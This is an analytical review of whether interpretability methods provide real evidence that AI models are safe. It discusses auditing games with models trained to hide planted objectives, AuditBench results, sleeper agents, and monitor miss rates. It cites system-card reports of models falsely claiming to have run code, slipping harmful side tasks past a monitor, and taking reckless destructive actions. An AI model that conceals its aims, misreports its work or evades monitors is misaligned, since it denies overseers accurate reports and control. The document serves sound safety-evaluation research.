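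Another classifier had learned to rely on the background. Its heat maps highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that this was not what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Its median rating was 2 with two of the methods and 3 with the third, integrated gradients. The sound classifier was rated no higher with integrated gradients. An explanation can therefore reveal a flaw without leading people to reject the model.

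Two years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know which cue to look for. They trained classifiers on images with an added cue, which was a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To confirm each flaw, they added the cue to other images. They counted a classifier as flawed if this moved more than 85% of the images into the associated class, and as sound if every cue moved fewer than 10%.

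The heat maps usually highlighted the cue when it was visible in the image, but they often did so even for classifiers that didn't rely on it. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled one that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For dog photographs with a tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had no reason to suspect one classifier more than the other. The maps did not reliably show when a classifier relied on blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

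Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from flawed and sound classifiers on images without the tag, to represent an engineer who doesn't know about it. They conclude that the maps wouldn't reveal the flaw. That seems right for a human viewer, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there, but the similarity scores are less clear. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak by their own rule, so the maps did differ. But maps from two sound classifiers might differ just as much, so their similarity would be a useful baseline. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another score for the same problem and concludes that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

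The 2022 paper also includes an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. All participants rated whether they would recommend the classifier, again from 1 to 5. Besides SmoothGrad heat maps, the researchers tested TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses, and a method that shows the most influential training images. The table gives median ratings.

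| | Not warned: sound | Not warned: flawed | Warned: sound | Warned: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the flawed classifier as highly as the sound one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the flawed classifier one point lower than the sound one, so some of the distrust these methods caused was warranted. But the flawed classifier's median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale, so people did not clearly reject it. Showing influential training images lowered the ratings of both classifiers, as method B did in the example.

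Only people who were warned and used TCAV rated the flawed classifier below the midpoint. TCAV can't find a cue that nobody suspects, because the user has to name the concept first.

### The auditing game

Most flaws in language models are not visible in a picture, and an investigator may have little idea what to look for. Researchers test methods for finding these flaws by deliberately training an unwanted behaviour into a model, which they then call a model organism.

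In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues used such a model in what they called an auditing game. They gave it the hidden objective of pleasing the reward model (a program that scores a language model's answers during training) and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques available and that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

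This shows that people can find a concealed objective with the help of interpretability tools. But it involved only one model and four teams, so it can't show how much any particular tool contributed. A team also can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

### AuditBench

Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to a much larger set of models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the models not to disclose it, giving 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

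The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it listed ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. One makes the model continue plain text, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third, prefilling, supplies the first words of its answer. White-box tools, which include most interpretability tools, read or alter the model's internal activity. The five white-box tools tested were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activity in the middle of the network into words), activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity) and two kinds of steering, which push the activity in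 a chosen direction.

| Extra tool | Found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

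The three best tools were all black-box. They helped only when a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them, which means that much of the benefit came from trying more inputs. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the models were trained. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. To keep the models from disclosing the behaviour, the researchers trained some only to imitate discreet answers and others with a method called KTO, which also penalized revealing answers.

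| Source of the behaviour | Training against disclosure | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Anyone who tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that interpretability tools help. On the models in the last row, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

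One case shows why a comparison with black-box tools is necessary. When the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts by chatting, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with prefilling and generated prompts, which require no access to the model's internals. The autoencoder helped by showing features related to regulation and criticism of government, which the agent followed up. Its result would be impressive without the comparison to prefilling and generated prompts.

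AuditBench measures hits but not false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes it easier to score well. An agent that always included flattery in its list would be right about the four flattery models, or 7% of the total, without examining any of them.

Later in 2026, *Introspection Adapters* reported that training language models to report behaviours they have learned substantially outperformed all earlier tools on AuditBench. This method is closer to asking the model than to reading its internal activity, though it still depends on access that an ordinary user doesn't have.

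### Planted and natural flaws

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one because training a model intensively on one strange behaviour can leave obvious traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with harmless behaviours, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. The behaviour was still much easier to find with interpretability tools in some models than in others. It was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. Detection was much harder still in models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers.

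Training a flaw into a model can also make the flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. When they re-examined 19 models from the submarine study's collection, the logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool that fails on a damaged model might therefore succeed on an undamaged one. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend checking that a model with a planted flaw still answers ordinary questions well, and that its reasoning and internal activity resemble the original model's.

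They then built medical models with more realistic flaws, such as choosing a lower dose for Asian patients. To check that ethnicity triggered the bias, they compared answers to matched cases that did and didn't mention it. An AI agent investigated 163 models with planted biases, with and without interpretability tools. All three tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

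Researchers can also look for odd behaviour that a model already has instead of planting a flaw. Karvonen and colleagues did this in their experiment on predicting the effects of edited prompts, and the tools that had helped in auditing games gave no benefit. They suggest this is because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt itself. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, that word may be active before the model answers an unrelated question. But if the cause is a misleading parameter name in the prompt, investigators learn nothing new from a tool that reports the name is active, because they can already read it there.

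A disadvantage of natural flaws, compared with planted ones, is that nobody knows their cause in advance. Editing the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did, can identify a cause only if an edit can isolate it. It can't show, for instance, whether a model behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested.

Researchers need to check that a planted flaw is present, because if a model doesn't show its planted behaviour, an investigator who finds nothing may be right. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) experimented on seven of the smaller models released with AuditBench, chosen by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original model.

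### Investigators who expect a flaw

AuditBench told the agent to identify a planted behaviour, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. People who expect a flaw probably look harder and so find it more often, but they may also mistake harmless oddities for evidence. In the 2022 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, warning people about spurious cues lowered the median rating of the sound classifier from 4 to 3 among those who saw only predictions, but their rating of the flawed classifier stayed at 4.

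Tests on models with known flaws should also include sound models, and investigators should not be told how many there are. The sound models should be as similar as possible to the flawed ones, including in how much extra training they have had, or investigators may detect the training instead of the flaw. Investigators should also be asked to name the defect, so that a vague suspicion earns no credit.

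Kane and colleagues used matched pairs of models. They trained five models to misbehave only when the prompt said that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out clear warnings of danger. For each model, they trained a partner to always behave well. They then tried ten prompting attacks designed to expose hidden behaviour. The attacks produced the misbehaviour equally often in both members of a pair, so without the partners the researchers would have counted many false alarms as hits.

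Their own method did separate the pairs. They briefly trained a small fraction of each model's parameters, usually 3–10%, on blatant examples of the misbehaviour. Models that already had the hidden behaviour learned to show it generally much faster than their partners. Explanation methods could also be tested on whether they separate such pairs, though this method is not an explanation method.

They also tested it on a natural flaw, the tendency of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim that it had run code when it hadn't. With 5% of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64% of the score it reached with full training. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in this model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model's safety training probably opposed those two behaviours directly. A test on another model, Gemma,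 instead used harmless control behaviours, such as answering in Greek, and the known flaw was again easier to bring out. But an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, much as a user of TCAV has to name a concept.

### Tools that succeed alone

A tool can produce good evidence that doesn't help an investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several causes. Agents often ignored a tool, and they never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted them from questions that would have worked. Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. For example, one planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents kept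 asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Researchers who look only at a tool's output might count an active feature as a detection, even though they recognized it as relevant only because they already knew the model's flaw. Measuring the investigator's final verdict avoids this mistake.

*Pando* (2026) points out that an apparent gain from a white-box tool may come from better questioning of the model rather than from information about its internals. To make the comparison fair, its benchmark gives every investigator the same set of questions and answers. It also varies whether the model explains its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, investigators who used only the model's answers did at least as well as those with any white-box tool. White-box tools can therefore show an advantage only when the model's explanation is missing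 or false, which is also when an auditor most needs them.

Some researchers argue that interpretability tools are valuable for suggesting hypotheses, even if investigators must check them by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from only a description of the behaviour. Four cases is a small sample, but the comparison is the right one, because a tool adds nothing by suggesting a hypothesis that an investigator would have thought of anyway.

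A test may also fail because the investigator is too weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might have understood what the programming features meant. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 in their own experiment, then checked for this problem by repeating it with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had Claude Fable 5 improve the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. The tools still gave no benefit.

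## Which measures count as safety evidence

A test result is evidence that a model is safe in some respect only if the result is likelier when the model is safe in that respect than when it isn't. If C is the stated contract, a pass supports the claim that a model upholds C only if

P(pass | the model upholds C) > P(pass | the model violates C).

The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which determines how far a pass should change somebody's belief:

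odds after the pass = odds before the pass × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a bank starts from even odds that its loan model is safe, and can choose between a lenient test and a searching one.

| | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Searching test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% | 11% |

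More safe models pass the lenient test, but the bank learns almost nothing from a pass because nearly all unsafe models pass too. A failure is more informative, since unsafe models fail twice as often as safe ones.

Most papers don't estimate the share of unsafe models that would pass, because this usually requires an experiment on models known to be unsafe. Sometimes reasoning alone is enough. For example, a bank that gives everyone the same explanation will get a perfect stability score whether or not its model uses race, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

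The bank's confidence that a loan model is safe should also depend on how common safe models are. If only one in ten is safe, passing the searching test raises the probability that a model is safe from 10% to 33%, so the model is still probably unsafe.

### The measures compared

The table applies the criterion to the main measures in interpretability papers.

| Measure | What it measures | What a pass rules out | How an unsafe model could pass | What it needs alongside it |
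|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How often a surrogate gives the model's output | A surrogate that predicts the model badly on familiar inputs | The surrogate uses a permitted feature that tracks the prohibited one | A test that changes the prohibited feature alone |
| Deletion and ablation tests | Whether the parts an explanation names affect the output | An explanation that names irrelevant parts | The explanation correctly names a prohibited cause, or omits a second cause | A judgement of the named causes, and a search for omitted ones |
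| Randomizing the model | Whether the explanation changes when the weights do | An explanation that ignores what the model learned | Any explanation that depends on the weights will change | Tests with subtler flaws |
| Hint test | How often written reasoning mentions a hint that changed the answer | Reasoning that usually hides that kind of hint | The model follows bad hints openly, or hides other influences | The rate at which hints change answers, and other kinds of hint |
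| Stability of the explanation | How little it changes when the input changes slightly | An explanation that varies with noise | The explanation is constant or heavily smoothed | A test of faithfulness |
| Robustness of the output | Whether the model stays correct when the input changes slightly | Frequent errors under the changes tested | The flaw involves other changes | Stronger attacks and other kinds of change |
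| Plausibility | Agreement with reasons people find good | An explanation that looks odd to the raters | The explanation omits the odd cause | Prior evidence of faithfulness |
| Simulatability | How well people predict the model's outputs | A model whose usual outputs surprise its users | The model is predictably bad, or fails in rare cases | A baseline without explanations, and a score for predicting failures |
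| The model's accuracy | How often it is correct on test cases | A high error rate on similar cases | It breaks another contract, or the test data share its flaw | Data from elsewhere, and tests of other contracts |
| People's accuracy with advice | How often they decide correctly | Advice that leads to many wrong decisions on these cases | The model is usually right, so deferring to it helps on average | Separate results for right and wrong advice |
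| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice | People who can't tell the two apart on these cases | Its errors in the test are easy to spot, and its other errors aren't | Errors like those expected in use |
| Trust questionnaires | How much trust people report | Widespread reported distrust | A fluent or empty explanation reassures people | A bad model for comparison, and a measure of behaviour |
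| Known-flaw tests | How often investigators find a defect | A method that can't expose that kind of defect | The model under audit has a different defect | Sound models, varied defects and investigators without the method |

### Disqualifying an explanation and supporting a model

Several of these measures can give grounds for rejecting an explanation, but they aren't evidence that the model is safe. A doctor should stop using a saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized, but a map that changes may still come from a bad network. Low fidelity and failed deletion tests are also reasons to reject an explanation. Instability is a weaker reason, since some correct explanations are unstable.

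Accuracy, robustness and direct tests of the contract can count as safety evidence because they measure the model's own behaviour. If a bank changes the race field on 10,000 applications and no decision changes, that is evidence that the model doesn't use the field, because a model that did would probably have changed at least some decisions.

A faithfulness score can contribute indirectly, by helping people judge how much to rely on an explanation's content. In Young's experiment with twelve models, written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 70% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Suppose an auditor starts from even odds that a model used such a hint, and the reasoning doesn't mention one. A model that used the hint would omit it about 30% of the time, and in the best case a model that didn't use it would always omit it. The auditor's belief that the model didn't use a hint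 should then rise to about 77%. It would rise to 62% for the model with the lowest mention rate (39.7%) and 91% for the model with the highest (89.9%). The calculation applies only to influences that the model would mention about as often as those hints.

Known-flaw tests provide the missing rates more directly. If an audit finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model is

(1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate).

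In the example of 20 biased and 20 sound loan models, investigators using method A had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. A clean audit with method A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.20 = 4.25 and raises the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 81%. With method B, which made investigators suspicious of every model, the ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 60%. The ratio without explanations is also 1.5 (0.90/0.60), so a clean audit with method B is no stronger evidence than one without explanations, even though method B doubled the hit rate.

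Real hit rates are lower. With the best tool on AuditBench, the investigating agent found the planted behaviour 58% of the time. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, a clean result with that tool would raise the probability that the behaviour is absent from 50% to only about 70%.

All these rates can change once developers aim for a good score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, describes how scores can improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain. Suppose a developer gives an unsafe model up to five attempts at the searching test, adjusting the model between attempts without ever repairing the flaw. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A safe model given the same five attempts will almost certainly pass, so a reported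 pass raises belief that the model is safe to 60% instead of 82%. Readers can't correct for this unless the developer reports the failed attempts.

### How a safety case would use the results

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers assemble evidence into a safety case. The standard definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to frontier AI, is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a template of claims, arguments and evidence. It sorts evidence into seven families, including empirical, mechanistic and field data. Interpretability results would presumably belong mostly to the mechanistic family.

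A safety case for the loan model might start from the claim that the model doesn't discriminate by race at this bank, and support it with four narrower claims:

1. The model doesn't use the race field. The evidence is that changing the field in 10,000 applications changed no decisions.
2. The model doesn't work out race from other inputs, such as the neighbourhood. The evidence is that an audit with method A found no sign of this.
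3. An audit with method A would probably have found it. The evidence is the hit rate of 80% and the false-alarm rate of 15% on similar models.
4. The bank will repeat the tests if the model or its customers change.

The second claim relies on interpretability, and it is weak evidence without the third. Many papers would offer a fidelity score or convincing heat maps here, but neither shows how often the method would miss a model that inferred race from neighbourhood. The third claim is also uncertain. A hit rate of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as 56%, and at that rate a clean audit would raise belief to about 66% instead of 81%.

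Reviewers of safety cases look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Here a defeater might be that none of the 20 biased models in the test used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. The bank would then have to run new tests or narrow its claim.

A safety case also used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is becoming less true, because reviewers are under pressure to work faster and AI can generate documents that look coherent when nobody understands what they describe. Under the criterion, a well-written safety case is now weaker evidence of understanding, because writers who don't understand the system are more likely than before to produce one.

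Barrett and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. First, whoever writes a safety case should list their simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision at hand. An auditor who labels an internal feature "neighbourhood", for example, would have to defend the label. Second, the person who makes the decision should show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but had nobody take them, so they don't yet know whether people who lack understanding would fail.

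They also found that companies like this one would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the underlying model, and that frontier developers don't provide one. The closest published documents are system cards, the technical reports that developers release with new models.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) includes an analysis of the model's internal activity, intended to study the model's intentions without relying on its written reasoning. There was good reason not to rely on that reasoning, since the card describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

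The analysis used natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each consists of two language models. One turns a snapshot of the target model's internal activity into text, and the other reconstructs the activity from that text alone. Researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction match the original as closely as possible. This training does not reward the text for being true, and the text does contain false details. For example, it might name a particular king when the prompt mentioned only his dynasty.

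A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside these readouts and looked for differences between the model's internal activity and what it had written. In one transcript, the model could not run code but reported that its second version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The readouts included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other cases, the model left out a caveat it thought important or knowingly failed a test of whether it would refuse a request.

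Anthropic concludes that the patterns are consistent with those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. To its credit, it published a list that is hardly flattering. But the measure doesn't fully support the conclusion, for three reasons:

- The investigator saw only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. If a model misbehaved without being noticed, its transcript was not in the sample.
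- All the internal activity came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version that Anthropic released.
- The card gives no estimate of how often this procedure would reveal a serious problem in a model that had one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They tested whether investigating agents could find the root cause of misbehaviour in the deliberately misaligned model from the 2025 auditing game, and agents with the readouts did better than those without. Machine Herald (2026), a news site, quotes Anthropic's figures for trials in which the agents had no access to the model's training data: under 3% succeeded without the readouts and 12–15% with them. The success rate rose at least fourfold, but agents with the readouts still missed the cause at least 85% of the time. If the same rates applied to a new model, and agents never raised false alarms,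 finding nothing would raise belief in its safety from 50% to 53% or 54%. The rates could be very different for another flaw or a more capable investigator, so this calculation illustrates why the success rate matters and is not an estimate for Mythos 5.1.

The same card reports roughly the right kind of figure for a monitor that reads transcripts. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without arousing the monitor's suspicion. The model succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning and in about 25% when it couldn't. These figures understate the monitor's miss rate because they count attempts in which the model failed at the side task as successes for the monitor. Still, a reader can use them to judge how much to trust a clean report from the monitor. A comparable test for the readouts would be to plant a hidden motive in a copy of the model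 and count how often the investigator found it.

Claims about what a model knows need a different comparison. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. This is good evidence of awareness only if the same signals are much rarer when the model takes the same action with permission. Otherwise, they may reflect only that the action was drastic.

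Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of comparison for another hidden state, a model's unspoken belief that someone is testing it. Nobody can observe the belief, so they compared situations in which it should be more or less likely. The readouts mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the readouts respond to something related to the belief, but it doesn't establish how often an individual readout is right.

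More modest claims are easier to support. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". One investigation began when an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. Readouts suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in their original languages. The researchers could confirm the fault by looking at the data, so they didn't have to trust the readouts.

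Ulurmak and Kurban point out that a developer's system card can be authoritative about what the developer did but isn't independent evidence of comparative safety. Outsiders have begun to check these cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined how transparent and verifiable the June card was, but did not set out to evaluate the models.

### Three proposals from 2026

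Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade explanation methods on five tiers:

1. The model predicts well, and the explanation is faithful and useful for a stated task.
2. Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently, preferably without knowing which ones are decoys.
3. The explanations are stable, and people from different fields understand them in the same way.
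4. The method works on dozens of datasets, including some where the right explanation is known.
5. The explanations lead to predictions that new experiments confirm.

Their best example is iterative random forests, a method that finds features that matter in combination. In a study of a heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations it suggested. This is an impressive finding about the disease, but explanations qualify for the fifth and highest tier by revealing facts about the world, and an unsafe model can reveal those too. If an explanation showed that a bank's loan model relied on neighbourhood, a new study might well confirm that neighbourhood predicts default. The method would then qualify for the highest tier even though the model was still breaking its contract.

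The tiers aren't cumulative either. Sanchez and Yu rate one neuroscience method "robust" on the fifth tier but only "partial" on the other four. Yu helped develop all four methods they grade. A better test of the tiers would include methods known to be bad, such as saliency maps that change little under randomization, and check that they get low grades.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about how a model works must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a translation model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. Suppose a neuron is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in the training data is male, the neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data, so telling them apart requires new sentences, such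 as ones about men who aren't doctors.

Falsifiability is necessary for safety evidence, because a result can support a claim only if some other result could have counted against it. It isn't sufficient, since the lenient test above is falsifiable and 90% of unsafe models pass it. Reproducibility isn't sufficient either, since some saliency maps reproduce almost perfectly even on a network with random weights. Prediction comes closest to the likelihood-ratio criterion, if the prediction is about a failure and would have been unlikely without the explanation. By Lee and colleagues' own assessment, none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and attention weights meet none of the three.

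The most detailed proposal comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability for safety. (Barez is also one of Lee's co-authors, so the two proposals are not entirely independent.) They recommend that researchers define the behaviour of interest, choose baselines, apply the method with varied settings, score it on five dimensions and report all five. The dimensions are attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Causal validity has three scores for a set of components S and a behaviour:

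- Necessity is the share of the model's performance on the behaviour that disappears when researchers ablate S.
- Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything except S, as in the usual tests of circuits.
- Specificity is the effect of ablating S on this behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on this and a set of control behaviours, all taken as positive numbers.

Suppose performance on a behaviour falls from 4 units to 1 when the components S are ablated, so necessity is 75%. If the ablation also changes two control behaviours by 1 unit and 0.5 units, specificity is 3/4.5, or 67%. Reporting these scores would greatly improve many papers, particularly since Barez and colleagues also call for comparisons with random components of the same size. But the scores measure how accurate the researchers' account of the components is, so the part of a loan model that penalizes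 applicants for their race could score close to 100% on all three.

The human dimension is closer to safety evidence. It includes whether people identify the cause of an error more often with an explanation than without one, which is a hit rate with a proper baseline. However, the proposed task shows people only outputs with errors, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger of false confidence with a hypothetical team that finds no "deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computations. If the circuit were equally likely to be anywhere, and the team would always recognize it when they examined it, the search would raise belief in its absence from 50% to only 59%. They recommend that researchers state what they covered and claim only that they found no such circuit there. This would be a useful rule for system cards. Of the three proposals,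 theirs would be the easiest to turn into a safety requirement, by adding sound models to the human tests and reporting hit and false-alarm rates.

### Trusting a track record

Some philosophers think that people can justifiably trust a system without any explanation of it. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018. They argued that people can justifiably trust the results of a simulation too complex for anyone to follow if they have good grounds to think it reliable, such as validation against known results, a history of success and the judgement of experts.

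This argument is strong and fits the criterion well. A reliable model is much more likely than an unreliable one to produce a long record of correct outputs. Trust based on the record is also warranted, because the record would get worse if the model did. For a contract that people can check easily and often, a bank probably doesn't need to explain its model.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose a model handles 1,000 independent cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, this would happen only about 0.004% of the time, so the bank can rule that rate out. If the rate were one in 10,000, it would happen about 90% of the time, so the record is almost no evidence against that rate. As a rule of thumb, after n cases without a failure, the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that failures are rarer than one in a million,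 it would need about three million cases without a failure. Barrett and colleagues similarly note that moving from everyday reliability to the level achieved in aviation requires a massive increase in evidence.

A track record also covers only conditions like those in which it was collected. Barez and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave well except in response to a trigger. Standard behavioural tests missed the hidden behaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity. Because the flaw was planted, it may have been unusually easy to detect. Even so, a reliabilist should want to look inside the model in such cases, because a good record is about equally likely whether or not the model has a hidden trigger.

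Barez and colleagues leave open whether people would still need to understand a model if they could guarantee its safety by other means. They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss. Experiments must determine whether it does so often enough to be indispensable, and on AuditBench the best tools used only a model's inputs and outputs.

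### Understanding as a goal

Many researchers study neural networks to learn how they work and claim no safety benefit. The criterion is not a criticism of their work. An account of how a small network learns to combine the elements of a mathematical group can be good science even if it never makes anyone safer. Barez and colleagues use the history of that problem to show how understanding develops. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023, another argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

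Such work may improve safety later, and rejecting it for not doing so now would be a mistake. The criterion applies when a paper also claims that its method makes models safer or more trustworthy. The history of the group problem is another reason for caution, since each of the first two accounts fitted the evidence well enough to persuade careful researchers.

### Combining weak evidence

A more practical defence of existing measures is that no single one has to be decisive. Doctors diagnose patients from several inconclusive signs, and auditors could do the same with models. If the tests' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so weak tests can add up to strong evidence, though it may take a great many of them. A model would have to pass 28 independent tests like the lenient one to provide as much evidence as one pass of the searching test, and about three quarters of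 safe models would fail at least one of the 28.

The more serious problem is that the tests may all miss the same flaws. Suppose each test in a series passes 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. In one scenario, the tests' errors are independent. In the other, half of the unsafe models have a flaw that none of the tests can detect, so they pass each test 90% of the time, like safe models. The other half pass only 30% of the time, so the overall pass rate for unsafe models is still 60%. The table shows the resulting probability that a model is safe in each scenario, starting from 50%.

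| Tests passed | Independent tests | Tests with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 64% |
| 5 | 88% | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 67% |

With a shared blind spot, belief can never rise above two thirds, however many tests the model passes.

Many interpretability measures probably miss the same problems, because researchers calculate them from the same explanation. In the bail study, the surrogate that produced the most trust left out race and still had high fidelity. It would probably have scored well on plausibility too, and its short rules were easy to apply. All four results were caused by the omission of race, so it would be wrong to count them as four pieces of evidence.

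A second measure helps only if it carries some information about safety, however weakly it correlates with the first. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between how plausible people thought GPT-4's explanations were and how well those explanations predicted its answers. The two measures may fail independently, but that doesn't show that either carries any information about safety.

Tests that use different sources of information are more likely to fail independently. Changing an applicant's race and rerunning the model doesn't rely on an explanation, so it can reveal a dependence on race that a misleading surrogate model hides. Internal readouts may likewise reveal when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. This is the best argument for combining interpretability with behavioural testing, as Barez and colleagues recommend.

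The share of problems caught also depends on how investigators combine the tests. Suppose behavioural monitoring and internal readouts each independently catch 80% of serious problems. If investigators apply both to every transcript, they will catch 96%. If they use the readouts only on transcripts that the monitoring has flagged, as in the September system card, they can't catch more than 80%. If they then dismiss every case that the readouts don't confirm, they will catch 64%. Running the readouts on a random sample of unflagged transcripts would show how much the monitoring had missed.
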